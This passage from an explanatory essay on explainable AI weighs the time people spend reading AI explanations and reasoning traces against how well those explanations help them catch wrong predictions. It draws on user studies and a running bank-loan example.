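In the table, people who saw traces accepted more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones, so the traces reduced underreliance and barely changed overreliance. This doesn't match the paper's abstract, which says that traces made people more likely to accept answers whether or not they were correct. The results for the rationale fit that description better. Arguments for and against look best, but each figure is based on only about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

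The benefit of the traces was also small compared with the effort of reading them. They raised the share of correct judgments from 53.8% to 60.4%, which is worth 1.65 cents per problem at $0.25 per correct judgment. At the pay rate in the maze experiments, 1.65 cents pays for about five seconds of work, which is too little time to read a trace for an engineering entrance question.

Participants rated the rationale helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the raw trace. But a different model wrote the rationale after seeing the answer. People who want to know how an AI reached its answer may therefore be more satisfied with text that played no part in producing it.

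When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Participants' confusion may have been a useful warning, since a wandering trace is sometimes a sign that the model is struggling. But they rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

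### When a developer should read the whole trace

A trace that is too long for the loan officer can still be worth reading for the system's developers, because finding a recurring fault lets them correct thousands of decisions, while the officer can correct only one.

Suppose a developer spends four hours reading one trace, which costs $400, and discovers that the system sometimes counts a transfer between the applicant's own accounts as income. If this error makes one decision in 200 wrong and the bank makes 20,000 decisions a year, fixing it prevents 100 wrong decisions a year. At $1,000 each, as in the earlier example, that saves $100,000. Reading traces would pay for itself even if only one in a hundred led to such a discovery.

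A developer can learn from the 97-step trace that the model is able to detect an impossible result without finding the mistake that caused it. According to Chen and colleagues, the model wrote that it needed to borrow one from the thousands column, but then did not reduce that digit. Later it kept arriving at impossible values, such as a single digit equal to 10, and went back to adjust the digits before it. The trace is of little use to someone who only wants the answer.

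Developers can also guard against misreading a trace by deleting or changing a step and running the model again, as Levy and colleagues did, to see whether that step affected the result. The loan officer usually can't do this because they have only the text.

### A proof that nobody has to follow

A person can be certain of some results without understanding any of the reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Sophie Huiberts calls one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The proof passed the proof checker Lean. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) and Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (2026) both report the result.

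The conjecture concerns polyhedra, which are shapes with flat sides, in any number of dimensions. Going from one corner of a cube to the opposite corner along its edges takes three steps. The conjecture held that the number of steps in the shortest route between any two corners of any polyhedron is at most some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. The length of these routes matters for the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under a set of limits, because the method moves from corner to corner along the edges. The conjecture is false, so for every such polynomial, some polyhedron has two corners whose shortest route is longer than the polynomial allows.

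Lean is a program that checks whether every step of a formally written proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. A reader who wants to know whether the conjecture is false only has to read some definitions, to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the conjecture they have in mind. They don't have to follow the argument.

In the formula for the checking benefit, p is now effectively 1. With no wrong answers left to catch, a person who checks the proof by hand can only make things worse by rejecting a correct result. A long proof is also no harder to accept than a short one, because the software does the checking.

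For the van loan, software can confirm the repayment arithmetic in a trace, but no program can prove that the applicant will repay.

Since the result is already known to be reliable, an explanation of the proof is useful only for understanding why it is true. A mathematician who spends a month on the explanation may learn why such polyhedra exist and how to build others, which could be well worth the time. Someone who only needs to know whether the conjecture holds can skip it.

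## Designing explanations around the reader's effort

No program can verify a loan decision the way a proof checker verifies a proof, so a bank has to decide how much of the loan officer's time an explanation should take and what the officer should gain from it.

### Making explanations quicker to follow

One way to reduce the reader's effort is to explain only why the prediction differs from what the reader expected, as people do when explaining things to each other. An officer who is inclined to approve the van loan because the applicant has few other debts wants to know why that isn't enough. The answer can be shorter because it leaves out everything the officer doesn't dispute. But the system has to infer what the officer is thinking.

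Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that explains how an AI's suggestion differs from what a person would probably choose. In their experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. One model suggested an exercise, such as pilates. A second model, trained on choices other people made without AI help, predicted the person's likely choice, such as resistance training. Software compared the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, and a language model put only the differences into words.

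People who saw these contrasts did no better during the task than people who saw an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice. They were right 56% of the time, compared with 58%, and both groups accepted 58% of the wrong suggestions. They didn't find the task reliably less demanding either. But they did better afterwards on new questions without the AI, getting 47% right, compared with 39% for people who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for people who had had no AI help.

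Contrasts may therefore suit a trainee better than an officer who wants to catch mistakes. However, contrasts had little chance of reducing overreliance in this experiment. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was even worse, so comparing the two couldn't lead anyone to the right answer.

Choosing which reasons to show involves a similar guess. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used an AI that judged whether film reviews were positive and highlighted the words behind each judgement. Some of these words, such as "this" and "to", had nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. The researchers asked people to mark the relevant words in ten reviews, trained a model to predict which other words people would consider relevant, and greyed out the rest.

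In a second experiment, new participants saw highlights selected in this way. They were right 81.8% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people who saw all the highlights, and overreliance fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. Based on the published figures, they also appear to have accepted slightly more of the right predictions, about 95% instead of 94%. However, they took just as long as people who saw all the highlights. In the first experiment, people had marked the relevant words themselves, which made the work more demanding and did not clearly improve accuracy, possibly because everyone judged the same 20 reviews and most mistakes came from two of them.

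The method worked partly because people know which words show that someone enjoyed a film. Loan officers may know much less about which entries predict default. Selection can also hide a problem. If the system marked applicants down for their postcode, a filter trained on what officers consider relevant might grey out the postcode, the entry an auditor most needs to see.

The maze experiments suggest putting the explanation on the case, in a form that makes mistakes visible. In a loan file, the system could mark the payments it counted as missed on the bank statement instead of listing them in a separate chart. An officer looking at a marked line might notice that the payment had arrived on time under the wrong account number. Unlike the maze display that changed colour at a wall, this design doesn't require the software to detect its own mistake.

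Specialists may only need a prediction they can compare with their own judgement. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-month study of a Norwegian hospital project whose AI estimated infants' risk of cerebral palsy from three-minute videos. Technical explanations of the model didn't satisfy the clinicians, but they came to trust the system when a simple graph let them compare its prediction with their own assessment. The trial involved three clinicians and nine infants. The clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on treatment, so the trial provides evidence about trust but not about whether the graph would improve decisions.

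### Controlling when detail appears

A designer can put a long explanation behind a button, so only people who want it spend time on it. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Some saw the AI's evidence for and against automatically, while others had to click for it. Of the 91 people with buttons, 57 opened both sides every time. They averaged 52 seconds per estimate as a group, compared with 56 for people who saw the evidence automatically, so the buttons saved little time. An officer on the thirtieth file of the day might click much less often than someone making four estimates for a bonus.

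Another approach is to start with a simple explanation and add detail in stages, which Aaron Springer and Steve Whittaker call progressive disclosure. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested staging in *Explaining AI Without Code* by giving 20 people three kinds of explanation of a machine-learning model. Half worked through them one at a time and half studied them together. Satisfaction didn't differ reliably, but with ten people in each group, only a large difference would have shown up. Experts were more critical of missing detail than beginners were, so a design for both needs to give experts a quick way to reach the last stage.

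Detail can also build up over many cases. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) gives readers one set of weights for typical cases and explains unusual cases as adjustments to it. In its house-price example, each bathroom adds $17,000 to the estimated price of a typical house. For a large house, the reader adds another $51,000 per bathroom. The software chooses where to divide the cases and is designed to keep as many adjustments as possible at zero.

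Suppose a bank's scorecard uses ten weights for established businesses and ten for new ones. An officer would have to learn 20 numbers. If only three weights differ, the incremental version needs 13, the ten original weights plus three adjustments. This helps an officer who reuses the weights across hundreds of files, but not an applicant who reads one explanation. Forcing the other adjustments to zero may also make the explanation describe the AI less accurately.

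An adaptive system would choose how much detail to show in each case. Under the assumptions of the maze example, checking 100 predictions adds about 39 right answers if the system is right 55% of the time, but none if it is right 98% of the time. The bank could show a full explanation for uncertain predictions and one line for the others, with more detail when the loan is large.

Giving shorter explanations for confident predictions works only if the system's confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong. If it assigns 98% confidence to a wrong prediction, the officer gets the shortest explanation when a long one would be most useful. Showing the full explanation for a random sample of confident predictions would help the bank find such mistakes.

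Adapting explanations to the person is harder. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking learned more from contrasts. They got 52% of later questions right, while low scorers got 42%. A bank is unlikely to give its staff personality tests before choosing their screens, but it could easily give trainees contrasts and experienced officers only the marked entries.

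### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions make it harder to accept a prediction without thinking. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment on three of them that Zana Buçinca's team reported in 2021. About 200 people looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. Some people saw its advice immediately. Others had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds before seeing it.

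| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter but barely changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong about one meal in four, so forcing appears to have lowered people's success on the other meals from roughly 72% to 67%. Even with forcing, people who got wrong advice did much worse than people who got no advice.

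Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, writes that participants preferred the forcing functions least. But in the table, they liked having no AI least, and the difference in preference between forcing functions and immediate advice could be due to chance. They rated the forcing functions as more complex. People who enjoy difficult thinking gained the most from forcing functions, yet they were the ones who clearly preferred immediate advice.

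A milder method shows only part of an explanation and leaves the reader to work out the rest. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

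People skip explanations because of the effort they take. Communications of the ACM reports an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people generally preferred to avoid mental effort. A 30-second wait makes accepting a prediction slower without making it harder to check, and someone who has to wait anyway loses no time by thinking. Leaving out half an explanation makes checking harder, which may be why partial explanations did worse than full ones.

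Forcing makes most sense when a check is worth more to the organisation than to the person doing it. If the officer's time costs $40 an hour, a 30-second wait costs the bank about 33 cents. When a right decision is worth $1,000, the wait covers its cost if it produces one more right decision in 3,000. For a $0.50 maze and a solver paid $12 an hour, the same wait would have to produce one more right answer in five. The meal experiment found no reliable gain in overall accuracy, so a bank shouldn't assume that the wait will improve decisions at all.

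Asking people to answer first doesn't always reduce overreliance either. In the exercise experiment, one group chose an exercise and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They accepted 59% of wrong suggestions, about the same as the other groups, and felt less competent than people who saw contrasts before choosing. An officer who dislikes the extra step can also enter any answer just to see the recommendation.

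### Offering evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller proposes a larger change, called evaluative AI. He compares two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it, which is how most AI systems that explain their recommendations behave. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, and only three chose Bluster.

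Miller argues for the change because a recommendation takes control away from the person accountable for the decision, and because it doesn't fit how experts decide. Experts usually think of a few likely answers by intuition, then look for evidence that supports or undermines each. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. The best performers quickly chose a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it.

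Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible conditions to three, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For one type of cancer, the tool might list the lesion's colour and bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis and its itchiness as evidence against. He recommends this approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider.

People who won't read one explanation may not read evidence about three options either. Miller accepts that people may ignore the evidence and that evaluative AI is unlikely to reduce cognitive load. He hopes they will pay more attention when they control what they examine and the tool follows their own way of thinking.

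The proposal also makes less difference when there are only two options. Evidence for rejecting the van loan is evidence against approving it, so the display is close to a chart of feature weights without the total. An officer can add up the bars to work out what the system would have recommended.

Three experiments have compared evidence without a recommendation to more conventional designs.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Accuracy with evidence only | Time |
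|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 302 | Put 12 houses into price bands | Better than with an explained recommendation | About 18 minutes in total with either |
| Kornowicz | 375 | Estimate four people's chances of a high income | No reliable difference | 52 seconds each with evidence on request, 41 with a recommendation alone |
| Benk and Miller | 290 | Find hidden themes in word puzzles | No reliable difference | 48.5 seconds each, compared with 28.9 with a recommendation alone |

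The most favourable results come from *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024). People who saw evidence about all three price bands agreed with 53% of the AI's wrong predictions, while people who saw a recommendation and the evidence for it agreed with 74%. The first group also disagreed with more of the right predictions, 24% compared with 18%. A third group saw only the evidence for the AI's prediction, without being told what the prediction was. They disagreed with 41% of the right predictions, probably because they couldn't tell what the evidence was meant to support.

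Half of the AI's predictions in this experiment were wrong, which favours any design that makes people agree with it less. If agreement with right and wrong predictions changed by the same amounts for a more accurate system, the design would do more harm than good once the system was right more than about 76% of the time, because people would reject too many right predictions. Evidence can also mislead people as badly as a recommendation. In a follow-up study, the evidence for one expensive house pointed to a medium price, and everyone who saw evidence for all the price bands chose medium.

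Unlike Le and colleagues, Kornowicz included a group who saw only the AI's prediction. That group had the best average score, and people who could request evidence had the worst, though the differences may be due to chance. The task had only two outcomes, which is the case where evaluative AI differs least from a chart of weights.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, argue that accuracy can hide a change in the kind of mistakes people make. Their participants decided whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. The researchers measured how much evidence people needed before saying yes:

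threshold = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real themes that people accept, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false themes they accept. Z converts a rate into its distance from 50%, in standard deviations. A threshold of zero is neutral, and someone who accepts half of the real themes and 16% of the false ones has a cautious threshold of about 0.5.

A recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with no AI, and adding an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could be chance. Benk and Miller describe the lower thresholds as a hidden bias. But the estimated starting threshold was 1.16, which is very cautious, so the recommendations may have moved people closer to neutral. Whether that helps depends on which mistake is worse. A lower threshold for predicting default would lead a bank to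 turn away more good customers and make fewer bad loans.

With language models, people can write out their own reasoning and have the AI respond to it. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with investment decisions in *AI, Help Me Think but for Myself*. It led to slightly better outcomes than ordinary recommendations, but the recommendations took less effort and gave people more new ideas. The tool *Criticality* finds evidence for and against each claim in an argument. In a test with 13 people, it produced better written reasons than ChatGPT 5 Pro, though better reasons don't guarantee better decisions.

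### Leaving the explanation out

In Kornowicz's study, the group with the best average score saw only a sentence such as "The AI suggests a probability of 70%", and took no longer than people who had no help. A confidence score like this is an obvious baseline for explanations to improve on, because it takes almost no time to read and shows people which predictions deserve a closer look.

The score is useful only if it is accurate, meaning that about 55 of every 100 applicants given a 55% chance of default do default. Even with an accurate score, the officer can't tell from it that the missed payments in one file are a clerical error, and a rejected applicant can't learn from it what to change.

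Practice can teach officers where the AI tends to fail. The bank could have them judge past files with the AI's help and then show them the real outcomes, so that they learn, for example, that the AI underestimates seasonal businesses. They could then recognise that weakness in new files without needing an explanation each time.

An audit shifts the effort to someone who can do it once for everyone. Suppose an auditor spends half an hour on each of 500 past loans, at $40 an hour. The audit costs $10,000, or 50 cents for each of the bank's 20,000 decisions a year. The same money would pay for about 45 seconds of an officer's time per decision. An officer couldn't use that time to discover that the system is wrong more often about women than about men, because the pattern appears only across many files. But the audit wouldn't correct a clerical error in the file an officer is reviewing today.

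### One prediction, three readers

Suppose the bank's system recommends rejection whenever the chance of default is above 50%, and it estimates the van buyer's chance at 55%. A clerk with thirty files to process, an auditor and the rejected applicant all need to know why it recommended rejection, but they have different decisions to make.

| Reader | Decision | What to show | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
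| Clerk | Whether to accept the recommendation | The two main reasons, marked in the file, and a way to correct an entry | About 15 seconds |
| Auditor | Whether the system and the clerk are working properly | The complete record, with comparisons across similar files | Hours or days |
| Applicant | Whether to dispute the decision or apply again later | The main reasons in plain words, and a change that would have led to approval | A few minutes, or longer if needed |

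The clerk sees that the system counted two missed payments and a business only fourteen months old. Clicking on a payment opens the original bank statement. If the payment arrived on time, the clerk corrects the entry and the system makes a new prediction. In the earlier chart, the missed payments added 25 percentage points, so the new prediction would be around 30% and the recommendation would change. The clerk doesn't have to do any arithmetic or judge whether 25 points was reasonable.

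The auditor needs everything the clerk's screen left out, including all eleven entries as the system received them, the weight of each one, the model version, and a record of what the clerk opened before deciding. Showing only selected reasons would mislead the auditor, who is looking for influences that nobody expected. The auditor also needs similar applicants' files for comparison.

A short letter to the applicant could state the two reasons and explain how to challenge the payment record. It could add that, with everything else unchanged, thirty months of self-employment would have led the system to recommend approval. The applicant could then send a bank statement or consider applying again in sixteen months. The letter shouldn't promise approval, because the applicant's finances and the bank's model may both have changed by then.

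### Testing a design before release

A test should compare the explanation with the prediction alone, using the same files and the people who will do the work. The bank would randomly assign officers to one version or the other, keep their usual workload and let them skip the explanation, as they could in practice. A third group could see an explanation with no useful content, such as random highlights. If this group does as well as the one with the real explanation, the explanation's content isn't responsible for any improvement over the prediction alone.

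The bank also needs files with known answers. Past loans provide them, but only for applicants the bank approved, so the test should also include realistic files with planted mistakes, such as a payment recorded under the wrong account. The bank should keep the results for right predictions separate from those for wrong ones.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 90% | 86% |
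| Wrong predictions accepted | 60% | 45% |
| Average time per file | 40 seconds | 65 seconds |

The chart reduces overreliance by 15 percentage points and increases underreliance by 4. If p is the system's accuracy in real use, the change in right decisions per 100 files is:

15(1 − p) − 4p

At 60% accuracy, the chart adds 3.6 right decisions per 100 files. The extra time costs about $28, so each additional right decision costs less than $8. At 80% accuracy, the chart leads to 0.2 fewer right decisions, and the bank still pays the $28. A report that gave only the fall in overreliance would make the chart look equally good in both cases. If turning away a good customer and making a bad loan have different costs, the bank should count those mistakes separately.

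The calculation does not account for people's tendency to check less when a system is usually right, so the share of wrong predictions in the test should be close to the share in real use. This requires a large test, because reliably detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40%, by the usual statistical standards, takes about 385 decisions on wrong predictions in each group. If the system is right 80% of the time, each group needs nearly 2,000 decisions in total, and more if each officer makes many of them.

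The computer should record when the officer opens the explanation, how long it stays open and when they decide. If few officers open it, shortening it or marking the file directly may help. If they read it carefully and still accept the same mistakes, a shorter version will save time but probably won't improve their decisions. If the design is meant to train officers, the bank should also test them later without the AI.

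Before the test, the bank should decide how large an improvement would justify the extra time. If the chart produces a smaller improvement, officers should see the prediction alone, and the bank can keep the chart on file for the auditor.
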